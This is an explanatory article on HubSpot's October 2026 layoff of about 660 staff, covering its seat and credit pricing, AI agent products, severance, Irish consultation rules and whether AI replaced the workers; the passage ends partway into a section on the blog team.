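# HubSpot's October 2026 job cuts and its move toward AI

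## What does HubSpot do, and how can AI lead a software company to cut jobs?

HubSpot, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep records of their customers and their marketing, sales and support dealings with them. In October 2026 the company announced that it would cut about 660 jobs, 7% of its staff, as part of a turn toward artificial intelligence (Stan, 2026, *HubSpot to cut 660 jobs as the company pivots to AI*).

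Brian Halligan and Dharmesh Shah founded HubSpot in 2005. Halligan ran it until Yamini Rangan took over as chief executive in September 2021. Rangan led the company when it announced the cuts, but Halligan returned to the job on 12 November 2026, according to Reuters' *HubSpot co-founder Brian Halligan returns as CEO* (2026). By then HubSpot had more than 311,000 customers, mostly small and medium-sized companies, up from 135,000 when Rangan took over.

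HubSpot aims its products at businesses with 2 to 2,000 employees that sell to other businesses, according to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to US regulators, for 2025. Its revenue that year was $3.1 billion. At the end of the year, it had 8,882 full-time employees, including 2,480 in Europe, and slightly more than half of its customers were outside the United States.

### Subscriptions and seats

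HubSpot's product is built around a shared database of customers and potential customers. The company sells sets of tools, called Hubs, that work with this database. Marketing Hub runs email campaigns and social media accounts, Sales Hub helps salespeople follow up enquiries and send quotes, and Service Hub handles support requests. Other Hubs cover websites, data and payments. If a visitor to an office furniture maker's website leaves their name, buys a desk and later complains that it arrived broken, the marketing, sales and service teams can all see the same customer record.

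HubSpot offers a basic version of its software for free and charges a subscription for fuller versions. Nearly all subscriptions last a year or less, and customers don't have to renew. The price depends on the plan and the number of paid seats, each of which is a licence for one named user. HubSpot's *Assign and manage seats*, a guide for customers, gives example prices of $45 a month for a general seat on the Professional plan and $90 for a seat with the full sales tools. Seats are free for people who only need to view records. Customers can add seats at any time but can reduce the number only at renewal.

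Companies have traditionally sold business software by the seat, but HubSpot adopted this pricing rather late. In 2014, as it prepared to go public, it offered three plans starting at between $2,400 and $28,800 a year and charged extra mainly for the number of contacts a customer stored, according to its draft prospectus, *Form S-1* (2014). It later sold seats for its sales and service tools, but it didn't introduce seat pricing across its products until March 2024, for new accounts and for older ones that chose to move. The change tied more of HubSpot's income to the number of people its customers employ in marketing, sales and support. Less than two years later, investors were selling software shares because they feared AI would shrink those teams.

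### How web search brought in customers

HubSpot's founders built the company on what they called inbound marketing, in which a business publishes useful material for buyers to find instead of interrupting them with cold calls and advertisements. The subtitle of their book on the subject begins *Get Found Using Google*. HubSpot used the method itself, publishing free articles on the questions that marketers and salespeople type into a search engine. Some readers left their contact details in a form on the site, which made them "leads", or people a salesperson could approach.

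The method brought in many potential customers at little cost. In its 2014 prospectus, HubSpot reported about 1.4 million blog visits and over 40,000 new leads a month. More than 77% of those leads came from inbound sources, with no direct marketing cost. HubSpot had about 11,000 customers at the time. It also relied on marketing agencies to recommend the software to their clients, and it still does. In 2025, about half of its revenue came from these agencies and the customers they brought in.

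Search is also part of what HubSpot sells. Its marketing software includes tools that help customers write articles and rank well in Google, which is how HubSpot itself found customers.

### What AI changes

The search channel weakened first. HubSpot's *Why is organic search traffic declining even with strong SEO?* explains that Google now places AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries, above both the ads and the ordinary results. Readers who find their answer there don't need to click on the article that supplied it. The analytics firm Semrush estimated that HubSpot's search traffic fell 36%, from 13.5 million visits in November 2024 to 8.6 million in December, according to MarTech's *HubSpot’s SEO collapse*.

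AI was probably not the whole cause. A fall that steep in a single month looks more like a change in Google's ranking rules than a change in readers' habits. MarTech suggested that Google might have stopped rewarding sites for articles outside their expertise, and HubSpot had published a great many of those. In *Did HubSpot really lose 80 percent of its organic traffic?*, Flanagan rejected that figure, which came from outside estimates, but confirmed a decline and blamed both AI answers and Google's new preference for depth over volume. Flanagan was a senior marketing executive at HubSpot and had an interest in playing the problem down. Still, according to the article, HubSpot lost readers who wanted information, while searches by people ready to buy or to solve a specific problem held up or grew.

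*HubSpot Has Rebuilt Its Funnel, and It’s Working* (Ward, 2025) reported remarks by Rangan that only 10% of HubSpot's leads came from the blog by August 2025. The 77% figure for 2014 is not directly comparable because it also covered social media, free tools and other unpaid sources. HubSpot kept growing despite the loss of readers. Its customer count rose 18% in the year to June 2025, and Flanagan credited podcasts, video and other channels that the company had been building since about 2019. But the company lost a cheap source of leads, and replacing it takes money and different staff.

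The threat to seats is simpler to calculate. An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task, such as answering a support ticket, with little or no human help. A customer with ten sales seats at $90 each a month pays HubSpot $900 a month. If agents let it manage with six salespeople, it will pay $540 a month after its next renewal, even if it uses the database as heavily as before. Dubach argues in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that revenue from business software in general can fall while customers go on using the product. In February, Salivio (2026) reported in *Agentic AI upends SaaS models & sparks valuation shock* that analysts and executives already saw the market moving away from seats. The S&P index of software shares lost about 20% that month. Jacobides and Puntoni (2026), two business-school professors, wrote that the fall reflected a belief that AI would undermine the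 business model that had made such software so profitable.

HubSpot can partly offset this loss by letting customers exchange the value of unused seats for credits, the prepaid units that its AI features consume. In the example above, HubSpot would keep the $360 if the customer wanted its agents rather than another company's. The predicted shrinkage had also not appeared in HubSpot's totals by the summer of 2026. Finance chief Kate Bueker told investors in August that seat revenue from existing customers was still growing, according to the transcript of HubSpot's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

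Rangan said on the same call that customers were also facing unpredictable AI bills from many suppliers, and that some were trimming or downgrading their HubSpot subscriptions to free up money. The debate about seats tends to miss that an AI product can reduce a CRM supplier's revenue without replacing any of the CRM's functions, because customers pay for both from the same budget.

The remaining threat is competition, and HubSpot's annual report lists new CRM companies built around AI among its rivals. The report also warns investors about general-purpose chatbots and agents, and about "vibe coding", in which a customer describes the software it wants in ordinary language and an AI writes it. A ten-person firm with simple needs might find that tempting. Dubach argues that investors have exaggerated this danger for systems that are deeply embedded in a company's daily work, because moving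 years of records and habits elsewhere is difficult. That gives HubSpot's customers a reason to stay, but their contracts are short, so those who decide to leave can do so within a year.

### Four explanations for a job cut

A software company under pressure from AI might respond without layoffs, by hiring more engineers, lowering its prices or accepting a smaller profit. When it does cut jobs and mentions AI, there are four main explanations, which show up differently in its staffing and accounts.

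**Substitution** means that the company cuts a job because AI now does the work. For example, a software firm installs an agent that settles half of its support tickets, then dismisses half of its support staff. If substitution explains a cut, the losses should fall mainly on teams whose tasks the AI can perform, and the AI should have been in regular use there before the cut. The company should also get the same amount of work done with fewer people. If tickets pile up, or the company quietly hires contractors to answer them, substitution is a poor explanation. In an intermediate case, managers cut jobs because they expect AI to take over the work later. This can look identical to substitution when the cuts are announced, and it becomes clear only in the following months whether the expectation was sound.

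Puri (2026) reported in *HubSpot Axes 660 Jobs as AI Reshapes Company* that Rangan denied savings from AI had driven HubSpot's cuts. On the August call two months earlier, Rangan had told investors that AI was now part of how the company built and sold its products, and said, "We're doing more with less." Both statements can be true, since a company may become more efficient and still cut jobs for another reason. But the denial alone cannot rule out that HubSpot was replacing workers with AI.

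**Reallocation** is a cut made to move money or posts to AI products. For example, a company closes the team that maintains its old email tool and spends the salaries on engineers who build an AI sales agent. The company has decided that it wants less of the dismissed staff's work, rather than passing that work to a machine. Signs of reallocation are new vacancies for AI roles and higher spending on research and development. Total staff numbers should fall by less than the number of announced cuts, or recover within a year or so. If the savings go to profit instead, the company has mostly just cut its costs.

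In a case of **lost demand**, AI has changed what customers buy or how they find it, so the company needs fewer people to serve them. For example, a firm that sells a writing tool might lose a third of its subscribers to chatbots and shrink its sales force to match. HubSpot's weaker search traffic could have a similar effect, since fewer leads would give salespeople less to do. In such a case, the company should see fewer new customers, more downgrades, and lower net revenue retention (this year's revenue from last year's customers as a percentage of what they paid last year) before it cuts jobs. These are better early signs than total revenue, because each quarter's subscription revenue comes partly from contracts signed in earlier quarters. HubSpot warned investors that, for this reason, a downturn in sales may not show in reported revenue until later.

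It is harder to show that AI caused the loss of demand, because customers also cut back in an ordinary slowdown. *What HubSpot (HUBS) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Byerly, 2026) reports that HubSpot's executives attributed slower purchases in November to both customers' changing approach to AI and tighter budgets. Comparing HubSpot with companies whose products AI barely affects would help separate the two causes. If those companies were losing sales at the same rate, AI would probably not be the main cause.

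**AI washing** is giving AI as the reason for job cuts that a company made for other reasons. For example, a company that hired too many people in good years might miss its profit target, dismiss the surplus staff and tell investors that it is becoming "AI-first". The case for AI washing is strong when an ordinary motive would be enough to explain the cuts and the company's claims about AI are vague, with no product, budget or change in working methods behind them. The case is stronger if managers planned the savings before they had an AI strategy.

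One such ordinary motive is to correct recent over-hiring. According to its annual report, HubSpot's workforce grew from 8,246 to 8,882 during 2025, a rise of 636, which is close to the number of jobs it cut the next autumn. In the same report, the company still expected its headcount to grow over the long term. These facts fit a correction of over-hiring, but they fit a sudden loss of demand equally well. Because Rangan said that AI efficiencies were not the cause, anyone accusing HubSpot of AI washing would have to make the unusual claim that it presented ordinary cost-cutting as an AI strategy, not that it exaggerated what its AI could do.

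One cut can have several of these causes at once. Suppose sales slow because customers are spending their money on AI, and a company decides it must save $50 million. It gets much of that by cutting jobs at its support desk, where an AI agent already handles the simple questions, and it puts $20 million of the savings into new AI products. Lost demand explains why the company cut at all, substitution explains why those workers lost their jobs and others did not, and reallocation explains where part of the money went. If the chief executive then speaks only of the new products, that is partly AI washing too. A useful test for each factor is whether the company would have cut as many jobs, and the same jobs, without it.

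## What did HubSpot announce, and who loses their job?

HubSpot's board approved the cuts on 1 October 2026, and Rangan told staff on 6 October. The company published Rangan's letter with an 8-K, the report US-listed companies file with regulators after important events. According to Stan, HubSpot expected to finish most of the cuts by the end of March 2027. By 7 October it had not said where the 660 job cuts would fall.

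HubSpot expected the cuts to cost $65 million to $75 million, mostly in severance, and planned to record most of that in the last quarter of 2026. That is about 7% to 8% of the $911.7 million in revenue that HubSpot (2026) reported for the second quarter. On the day of the announcement, the company also reaffirmed the revenue forecast it had given investors, so it evidently did not expect the cuts to disrupt sales much in the short term.

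HubSpot's shares were down roughly 45% for the year on 7 October. That figure covers more than nine months of trading, so it doesn't isolate investors' reaction to the news.

The announcement also leaves the size of the workforce uncertain. If 660 jobs were exactly 7% of the total, HubSpot had about 9,400 employees, roughly 550 more than the 8,882 it reported at the end of 2025. But 660 is 7.4% of 8,882, which also rounds to 7%, so headcount may have kept growing during 2026 or barely changed.

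### Severance

HubSpot's severance package includes health cover, career support and up to 30 weeks' base salary, according to Puri. For someone earning $120,000 a year, the maximum payment would be about $69,000. It is unclear how the payment depends on country or length of service.

The expected charge is about $98,000 to $114,000 per job. Thirty weeks of base pay would come to that much only for people earning about $171,000 to $197,000 a year. Either the people leaving are well paid on average, the charge includes substantial costs beyond base pay, such as health cover, or both are true.

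HubSpot cut the same proportion of its jobs in January 2023. The table compares the two cuts, using the earlier 8-K from HubSpot (2023), HubSpot's (2023) letter to staff, and a record from Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large restructurings.

| | January 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | About 500 | About 660 |
| Share of workforce | 7% | 7% |
| Expected completion | End of March 2023 | End of March 2027 |
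| Total charge | $72 million to $105 million | $65 million to $75 million |
| Severance | $24 million to $31 million | Most of the total |
| Longest severance period | 5 months | 30 weeks (about 7 months) |

The 2023 total was higher because that plan also included giving up office space. Severance alone came to about $48,000 to $62,000 per job that year. If severance makes up 80% of the 2026 charge, it would be about $79,000 to $91,000 per job. The longer maximum payment period would explain part of the increase.

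In its 2023 letter, HubSpot also told staff that support would vary by region, and it extended medical benefits only "where possible". It let people keep their laptops and gave them some of their promised shares early. The 2026 terms may differ, but a single package for every country would depart from HubSpot's earlier practice.

### Which jobs are going

Managers are probably among those leaving. The best evidence is that HubSpot was reorganising around what Puri describes as a flatter structure, which normally means fewer layers of management. The high cost per job also fits this, but it is weak evidence because generous benefits would raise the cost too. Neither shows how many managers are leaving, or how the other losses divide between engineering, sales and support.

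Earlier cuts offer little further guidance on who will lose their jobs. HubSpot did not specify the affected locations in 2023 either, according to Eurofound. The recruitment firm KORE1 says a reorganisation in early 2024 removed about 50 roles, mostly in design and user research, but a cut of 660 jobs is too large to fall mainly on those specialised teams.

About 28% of HubSpot's employees worked in Europe at the end of 2025, so Europe would lose about 180 jobs if the company spread the cuts evenly. HubSpot's European headquarters is in Ireland, where the company had about 1,000 employees in early 2023. A 7% cut there would remove about 70 jobs. These figures are only illustrations, since a company that is changing its strategy has little reason to cut every office equally.

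### What Irish law requires

HubSpot said in its 8-K that the timetable was "subject to local law and consultation requirements". In Ireland, a large employer can't dismiss many people at once without first consulting their representatives. Stan sets out the rules for an employer with 300 or more staff:

1. If the employer proposes at least 30 redundancies within 30 days, they count as a collective redundancy.
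2. The employer must start consultation at least 30 days before it gives the first employee notice.
3. The employer must also notify the government minister responsible, and no dismissal can take effect until 30 days after that.

Ignoring these rules is a criminal offence, punishable by a fine of up to €250,000. HubSpot would reach the threshold for the rules by cutting 3% of a 1,000-person Irish workforce, less than half the company-wide rate.

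If HubSpot began consulting in Dublin on 6 October, it could give the first notices on 5 November. If it also notified the minister that day, the first dismissals could take effect on 5 December. Notifying the minister earlier would let the two waiting periods overlap, although employees would still have to work their notice periods or be paid for them.

HubSpot allowed itself almost six months, so the legal minimum alone should not push the cuts past March, though a late start or a long consultation could. HubSpot warned investors that the charges might come at a different time than expected, which could mean recording more of the cost in 2027.

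The number of Irish job losses is also less certain than a company-wide announcement suggests, because staff representatives can propose ways to avoid some of them during consultation. In July, The Irish Times' *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (2026) reported that TikTok planned 300 redundancies in the city, subject to consultation with staff and their union. Five days before HubSpot's announcement, The Irish Times' *Workday to cut jobs in Dublin HQ* (2026) reported that Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, was also cutting jobs there, with up to 80 roles at risk. Anyone HubSpot dismisses in Dublin may therefore be competing for work with people leaving other technology companies.

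## What AI products does HubSpot now want to sell?

In August, two months before the job cuts, Rangan told investors that the past 20 years had been about helping teams do more work with software, and that the next 20 would be about helping them get better outcomes with AI, according to the transcript of HubSpot's call. HubSpot uses "outcomes" to mean finished pieces of work, such as an answered support question or a company worth contacting. Firms that buy ordinary software have to set it up, train their staff and do the work themselves. When they buy an outcome, an AI agent does the work and they pay for the result.

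HubSpot uses the word "outcome" loosely. According to its price list of 25 November 2026, HubSpot charges for Customer Agent only when it resolves a conversation, which is an outcome in the ordinary sense. But it charges for Prospecting Agent each time the agent recommends contacting a potential buyer, whether or not that buyer places an order. It also charges for every answer Data Agent generates about a record, whether or not the answer is useful.

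### What each product does

Customer Agent answers questions from a firm's customers. Prospecting Agent helps the sales team by looking for signs that a company may be ready to buy, picking out the most likely buyers and drafting a personal message to each. In HubSpot's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Rangan said that the online form company Jotform had tested Prospecting Agent against its own salespeople and found that it judged leads about as well as they did. Jotform then fully automated the process and bought 625,000 credits a month, worth about $6,250 at list price. HubSpot picks the customers it talks about, so Jotform's results may be better than most.

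Data Agent fills gaps in customer records and ranks the companies that look like the best fit. A related tool listens to sales conversations, suggests updates to the record and drafts the follow-up email. Rangan said customers tend to start with these internal tools and take longer to trust an agent that deals directly with their own customers.

Breeze Assistant is a chat window for operating HubSpot in ordinary language. A user can ask it to build a report, set up an automation or run an agent. HubSpot includes it in the price of a seat.

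AEO, short for answer engine optimisation, is HubSpot's response to the change that damaged its own search traffic. It shows marketers how their brand appears in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and suggests what to do about it. The standard allowance on HubSpot's US price page is 50 questions, which the tool puts to three AI services every day. HubSpot launched AEO in April 2026 and also sells it separately from the rest of its marketing software.

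Agent Builder, launched in July, lets customers and partners build their own agents, and Agent Hub gives them one place to manage all their agents, whoever built them. One partner, SmartBug Media, has built 20 agents for tasks such as researching sales prospects and checking proposals. Agent Builder may also help HubSpot compete with vibe coding, since customers who want a custom tool can now build one without leaving the CRM.

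HubSpot announced a rebuilt version of its whole platform on 16 September, three weeks before the cuts. According to *HubSpot rebuilds its CRM platform around contextual AI* (Gillin, 2026), the new CRM automatically collects information from calls, emails and meetings, and a feature called Context Home scores how complete a firm's data is. Breeze Assistant can now take a goal, such as planning a campaign, and choose the agents to carry it out. Marketing Studio, another new feature, points out problems such as leads that nobody has followed up.

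HubSpot's main argument for buying its agents instead of a rival's is that an agent works better when it knows the customer's history. The rebuild follows from this argument. In Constellation Research's *HubSpot’s strategy*, Rangan said that AI without such data can only guess at the work to be done. The argument is plausible, but the evidence HubSpot offered in September was weak. It said that early users of Marketing Studio created 81% more campaigns. That figure measures activity, not sales, and firms that try new marketing tools early may be unusually active anyway. Gillin noted that HubSpot did not explain how it had calculated its wider comparisons.

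### One support ticket, from start to finish

Suppose that someone buys a desk from the office furniture maker in the earlier example, finds a leg missing and sends a WhatsApp message on a Saturday night. If the furniture maker uses Customer Agent, the ticket would go roughly like this:

1. The message reaches the agent, which also covers email and the firm's website, according to The Letter Two's *HubSpot Moves Breeze Agents to Outcome-Based Pricing* (2026).
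2. The agent looks for an answer in the firm's knowledge base, the collection of help articles on which the firm has trained it. It can also check the buyer's record in the CRM.
3. It replies, perhaps with the replacement policy and a request for the order number.
4. If that settles the matter, HubSpot counts the conversation as resolved and deducts 50 credits from the firm's balance.
5. If it doesn't, the agent passes the ticket to a person, and the firm pays nothing for the agent's attempt. HubSpot is testing a feature that writes a summary for whoever takes over.

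A customer's bill depends on which conversations count as "resolved". Resolve247's *HubSpot Breeze Pricing Change* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, warns that HubSpot defines the term broadly, so customers may pay for more conversations than they expect. If the count includes buyers who gave up, it would also inflate the agent's success rate. HubSpot reported a rate of 65% in April 2026, 70% in May and 72% in August.

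A high resolution rate doesn't reduce people's work by the same amount. Rangan gave the example of Sesame HR, a software company with 400 employees that could previously respond to only 70% of its support tickets. With Customer Agent, it responds to all of them, and the agent resolves 60% alone. Out of every 100 tickets, people used to handle 70 and now handle about 40, because half of the 60 that the agent resolves would previously have gone unanswered.

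### Paying for results

On 14 April 2026, HubSpot changed the price of Customer Agent from $1 for every conversation, resolved or not, to $0.50 for each resolved conversation. HubSpot used to charge monthly for each contact that Prospecting Agent monitored, but now charges $1 for each lead it recommends. HubSpot also introduced free 28-day trials of both agents. Customers still pay in credits, which cost one cent each.

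HubSpot said it made the change because customers wanted to see an agent work on their own data before committing to it and wanted predictable bills. Customers can now limit spending on each feature. HubSpot was also following its competitors. *HubSpot Joins the Outcome-Based Pricing Revolution* (Fisher, 2026) lists Zendesk, Salesforce and AWS as other companies moving toward payment for results.

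The new prices are much lower. A firm with 1,000 conversations a month used to pay $1,000 and now pays $360 if the agent resolves 72% of them. HubSpot would need almost three times as many conversations to earn the same revenue from Customer Agent. The company told investors to expect slower sales while customers tried the products out.

### Seats combined with credits

HubSpot then began to change how it sells everything else. On the older plans, customers choose among separate Hubs, each with its own fees, and pay extra as their list of marketing contacts grows. On the new plan, they choose one edition of the whole platform, pay for each seat and receive a monthly allowance of credits, with no separate charge for marketing contacts. A full seat covers the marketing, sales and service tools, while a cheaper "Ops" seat is for people who build reports and automations.

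HubSpot piloted this plan in the Nordic countries and Benelux, then extended it to new customers across Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the start of October. Martech Notes' *HubSpot Launches Seats-and-Credits Pricing for New EMEA Customers* (2026) reported the change on 2 October, the day after the board approved the job cuts. Existing customers stay on their older plans, and HubSpot has set no date for moving them. Its terms allow it to move them, according to Probert (2026) in *How Much Does HubSpot Cost in the UK?*, a guide from an agency that sells HubSpot's software.

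Byerly reports that Rangan said in November that customers in the pilot regions used two to three times as many credits as customers elsewhere. Rangan also said that HubSpot had more Pro+ customers there (those on its Professional or Enterprise plans) and that the average selling price was lower. Rangan did not say whether the extra customers made up for the lower price, which HubSpot most needs to know before it extends the plan further.

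The result for credits is also less impressive than it looks, because the new price list charges credits for marketing emails and automated workflow steps, which the older plans largely include. Customers in the pilot could therefore have used far more credits without giving AI agents any more work. HubSpot has also been adjusting its prices. In May, a full Professional seat in the Nordic pilot started at €120 a month, according to an earlier version of the price list. By late November, the equivalent seat on the European plan started at €100.

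### What a small firm would pay

The table is based on a hypothetical firm with eight users, six of whom work in marketing, sales and support while two look after reports and automations. The firm receives 1,000 support tickets a month, and Customer Agent resolves 720 of them, using 36,000 credits. Prices are list prices for the Professional edition in late November 2026, before tax and set-up fees.

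| Monthly cost | New European plan | Older plan, US prices |
|---|---|---|
| Six main users | €600 | $1,300 |
| Two further users | €100 | $90 |
| Credits included | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Extra credits for Customer Agent | €260 (26,000 credits) | $310 (31,000 credits) |
| Total | €960 | $1,700 |

The new plan looks far cheaper for this firm, consistent with the lower selling prices in the pilot. But if the firm also sends 2,000 marketing emails a month and runs many automated workflows, it would need a €200 email package and a €150 workflow package, raising its bill to €1,310. It would also pay €100 more for Customer Agent if other features had already used up its included credits.

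The example also shows how credits could protect HubSpot if its customers employ fewer people. Two hundred resolved tickets bring in €100, as much as one full seat. If Customer Agent lets this firm give up two seats, HubSpot loses €200 a month in seat fees and gains €260 from credits. If the firm gives up three, HubSpot loses more than it gains. Credits are probably also less profitable than seats, because HubSpot has to pay for computing each time an agent does something.

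### How many customers use the agents

The table shows how many customers had activated each of the main agents, according to Rangan's prepared remarks on the May and August calls. The last column compares the August figures with HubSpot's total of about 306,000 customers.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Agent | Over 9,000 | Over 10,000 | 3% |
| Prospecting Agent | Nearly 14,000 | Almost 17,000 | 6% |
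| Data Agent | Over 9,000 | Over 16,000 | 5% |

While answering questions in August, Rangan said Customer Agent had 18,000 customers, which appears to have been a slip. The shares of customers that have activated agents understate demand somewhat, because HubSpot offers Customer Agent and Prospecting Agent only to Pro+ customers. But a customer that activates an agent may hardly use it.

About 9% of Pro+ customers used HubSpot's agents at the start of 2026. That share reached the mid-teens by August and 20% in the third quarter. HubSpot also reported in August that more than 55% of Pro+ customers used either an agent or Breeze Assistant. That figure is a poor measure of demand for agents because more than half of Pro+ customers were using the assistant, which comes with their seats.

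The newer products drew interest quickly. By August, 32% of Pro+ customers with Marketing Hub had activated AEO, and nearly 16,000 customers started a trial of the separate version in the second quarter. More than 2,700 customers had activated the test version of Agent Builder and Agent Hub.

Credit use has also grown fast, rising 67% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, monthly use was nearly 2.5 times what it was at the start of the year. Customer Agent accounted for 53% of the credits in the first quarter, but in August Rangan said that use was now spread evenly across Customer Agent, Prospecting Agent, Data Agent and a tool that detects interest from buyers.

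Much of that shift probably came from the price cut, because Customer Agent now uses about a third as many credits for the same number of conversations. If customers had used every product exactly as before, Customer Agent's share of credits would still have fallen from 53% to about a third in the second quarter, and total credit consumption would have dropped by more than a quarter. Total consumption grew instead, so customers must have been giving the agents considerably more work, although some of that work may have been free.

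None of these figures is revenue. On a call in August, an analyst asked how much of the credit use customers had paid for, and how much came from trials and included allowances. Rangan said the total covered both included and additional credits, but did not break it down. HubSpot gave no revenue figure for credits or agents on the call. Finance chief Kate Bueker said the lower prices and free trials were holding back growth in credit sales for now.

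If all 10,000 Customer Agent customers paid €260 a month for extra credits, like the firm in the example, HubSpot would collect about €31 million a year, or around 1% of the roughly $3.7 billion in revenue it expected for 2026. The real figure could be higher or lower, but Customer Agent would need many more customers, or much bigger ones, to make up for a serious loss of seats.

### The dispute over customer data

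HubSpot's agents are useful because they draw on history that belongs to its customers, and in July 2026 the company misjudged how customers felt about that. On 1 July it announced that it would use some of their data in a new AI feature for finding sales leads, The Information reported. HubSpot planned to collect the data by default, so customers who objected would have to opt out. It also said it might share with other customers business contact details, employer information and signals about whether emails were being delivered.

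Customers protested, and HubSpot dropped the plan four days later. Their anger is understandable, because a company's contact list can take years to build, and details from it might have gone to other customers, possibly including direct competitors.

The reversal made it harder for HubSpot to pool data from hundreds of thousands of businesses, which a new competitor could not easily copy. HubSpot's agents could still use a firm's own records to do that firm's work. The Information also saw the episode as a sign of how much power customers now have over software suppliers, which fear losing them to AI companies.

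### What this way of selling requires of staff

HubSpot has found that customers need a lot of support during free trials. Rangan said in August that the trials had worked best with larger customers, because HubSpot's teams and partners were there to help. Someone has to connect the customer's data, check that the help articles are accurate and decide which questions the agent should leave to people.

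By November, HubSpot was adding partners and solution consultants, who help a customer fit the product to its business, to turn larger customers' trials into paid use. Trials of agents had risen 64% in one quarter, so they had plenty of work. For smaller customers, the company was working on simpler onboarding and pricing instead, probably because of cost. The firm in the example pays about €11,500 a year, which wouldn't cover much of a consultant's time, while HubSpot's largest deals are worth more than $120,000 a year.

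In April, HubSpot took its sales staff off selling for part of the month to train them on the new products and on credits. They now have to help customers estimate how many tickets an agent will resolve and what that will cost, whereas before they could demonstrate a feature and count the users. HubSpot has also increased its incentives for partners to build agents, which moves some of the technical work to people it doesn't employ.

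HubSpot has not linked any of the 660 job cuts to its new way of selling, but the change could reduce its need for some kinds of work. If small firms can try an agent, set it up and buy credits without help, HubSpot will need fewer people to sell to them and guide them through the first weeks. A single edition with two types of seat should also take less time to explain and quote than a collection of Hubs with separate prices.

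These savings may take a while. HubSpot still requires new Professional and Enterprise customers to buy onboarding, according to Probert, so guided set-up remains part of the product. While existing customers stay on the older plans, sales, billing and support staff also have to deal with two pricing systems.

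## Did AI replace the workers, as far as anyone can tell?

AI probably did not replace the workers in the direct sense of taking over the work of 660 people before HubSpot dismissed them, but no one outside the company can rule that out. HubSpot did not say which jobs would go when it announced the cuts, and by then AI was doing a good deal of work that its employees used to do.

### What Rangan's letter argued

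In the letter of 6 October, Rangan attributed the cuts to HubSpot's move from making software that helps customers grow to "delivering outcomes for them with AI". The flatter structure was part of the same reorganisation. Rangan also wrote, in the line Stan quotes, that the decision "is not driven by AI-related efficiencies".

Some coverage treated this as a contradiction. The headline of Puri's article described AI as reshaping HubSpot "despite" the chief executive's denial. The summary of CBS News' *HubSpot layoffs to affect 660 employees at Cambridge-based company amid AI shift* mentioned only the need for an AI strategy.

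The two statements are compatible, though. A newspaper that closes its printing plant and hires web developers is dismissing printers because of the internet, even though computers haven't taken over the printers' work. Similarly, Rangan denied that AI was replacing the workers and described something closer to reallocation, in which HubSpot wanted less of one kind of work and more of another.

The phrase "driven by" also limits the denial to the motive for the decision. HubSpot could have decided to cut jobs for strategic reasons and then picked the ones that AI had made easiest to do without. Or its managers could have been counting on efficiencies that had not arrived yet. That would have taken some confidence, and in February, according to a Fortune headline, Rangan said she didn't know what jobs would look like in two years.

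HubSpot had reasons both to credit AI for the cuts and to avoid doing so. It sells seats to marketing, sales and support teams, so saying that AI had let it dismiss its own salespeople would have encouraged customers to cut staff and seats too. But it also sells AI agents that are supposed to save labour, and a company keen to exaggerate what its agents could do would have said that they had reduced its own need for staff.

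### What AI was already doing at HubSpot

The best evidence against the denial comes from a series Rangan published in April 2026, six months before the cuts, on HubSpot's own use of AI. *How we Build with AI* covers engineering, *How we Grow with Agent-first GTM* covers finding and serving customers ("GTM" is short for go-to-market), and *How we Operate as an AI-first Company* covers the organisation as a whole. The table gives the figures most relevant to jobs.

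| Area | What AI does | Result HubSpot reported |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writes, tests and corrects code | 73% more lines of code updated per engineer |
| Customer support | Answers enquiries | AI resolves about 60% alone |
| Website chat | Assesses visitors and books sales meetings | AI handles 82% of chats alone |
| Blog | Helps to write articles | 60% fewer writer hours per article |
| Recruitment | Schedules interviews | AI does 80% of scheduling tasks |

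HubSpot came closest to saying that AI had replaced workers when it described its website chat. Rangan wrote that the company had once relied partly on "inbound chat teams" to find customers and now used AI. The chatbot had also begun to sell the cheaper Starter plan by itself. Rangan did not say what happened to the people on those teams.

AI also does some of the work of HubSpot's sales staff. SmarterX's *How HubSpot Rebuilt Its Go-to-Market Model Around AI*, based on an interview with chief customer officer Jon Dick, describes an agent that researches companies and flags those worth contacting. Sales development representatives, who find and approach potential buyers, would otherwise do that work. Another agent answers technical questions that would otherwise need a specialist.

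HubSpot has reported the results carelessly, however. In one April article, Rangan credited AI-personalised outreach with more than 10,000 sales meetings a quarter. Another April article credited the website chatbot with what looks like the same 10,000. Rangan also conceded that email alone produces only a small percentage of meetings, so HubSpot rebuilt the prospecting agent to hand tasks to its salespeople at the right moment. People evidently still do much of the work of getting meetings.

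HubSpot's engineering team began in 2023 with a tool that suggested the next lines of code. It then moved to agents that complete whole tasks, and engineers wanted to run several of them overnight. Rangan says HubSpot gave each agent an isolated copy of a developer's working environment, where the agent compiles the code, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again until everything works. By April 2026, every HubSpot engineer used AI.

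A longer program can do the same job as a shorter one, so a 73% increase in lines of code doesn't mean that 58 engineers could do what 100 did before. HubSpot was also launching products quickly in 2026, including Agent Builder and the rebuilt CRM, so at least some of the extra output went into new software rather than allowing a smaller engineering team.

Support is a better test of substitution because HubSpot could see whether customers noticed the difference. According to SmarterX, the share of enquiries that AI resolved was high at first, but customer satisfaction fell. Dick's team then made satisfaction the priority, and both measures rose. So HubSpot seems to have found a way for AI to do much of this work without a lasting loss of quality, as substitution requires. Whether it then needed fewer support staff depends on how many more enquiries its growing customer base was sending.

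Some of AI's effect on employment would not show up as layoffs. Rangan reported that HubSpot's recruiters scheduled 90% more interviews with no additional staff, so AI may have removed the need for jobs HubSpot would otherwise have created. In a test of video advertising, AI produced spots for $300 to $3,000, compared with $300,000 to $500,000 for traditional production. Savings like that may come largely from paying outside production companies less.

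All these figures come from HubSpot, which presented its own experience as a model for customers. *HubSpot reclaims time for creativity with Claude*, a customer story published by Anthropic, whose AI HubSpot uses, gives a productivity gain of up to 40% in web development and content creation. According to a note at the end, the statistics are illustrative and come from HubSpot's internal analysis of selected uses in particular departments. If HubSpot overstated its gains, AI had replaced less work than the April series implies, and the October denial is easier to believe.

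### The blog team

Among HubSpot's staff, the blog writers have the best-documented change in how they work. The team switched to an AI-first writing process in June 2025. In HubSpot's *What actually happened when our blog went AI-first*, the team's manager, Jamie Juviler, recalled being excited about fixing an inefficient process but worried about the writers, many of whom had taken the job because they loved writing.

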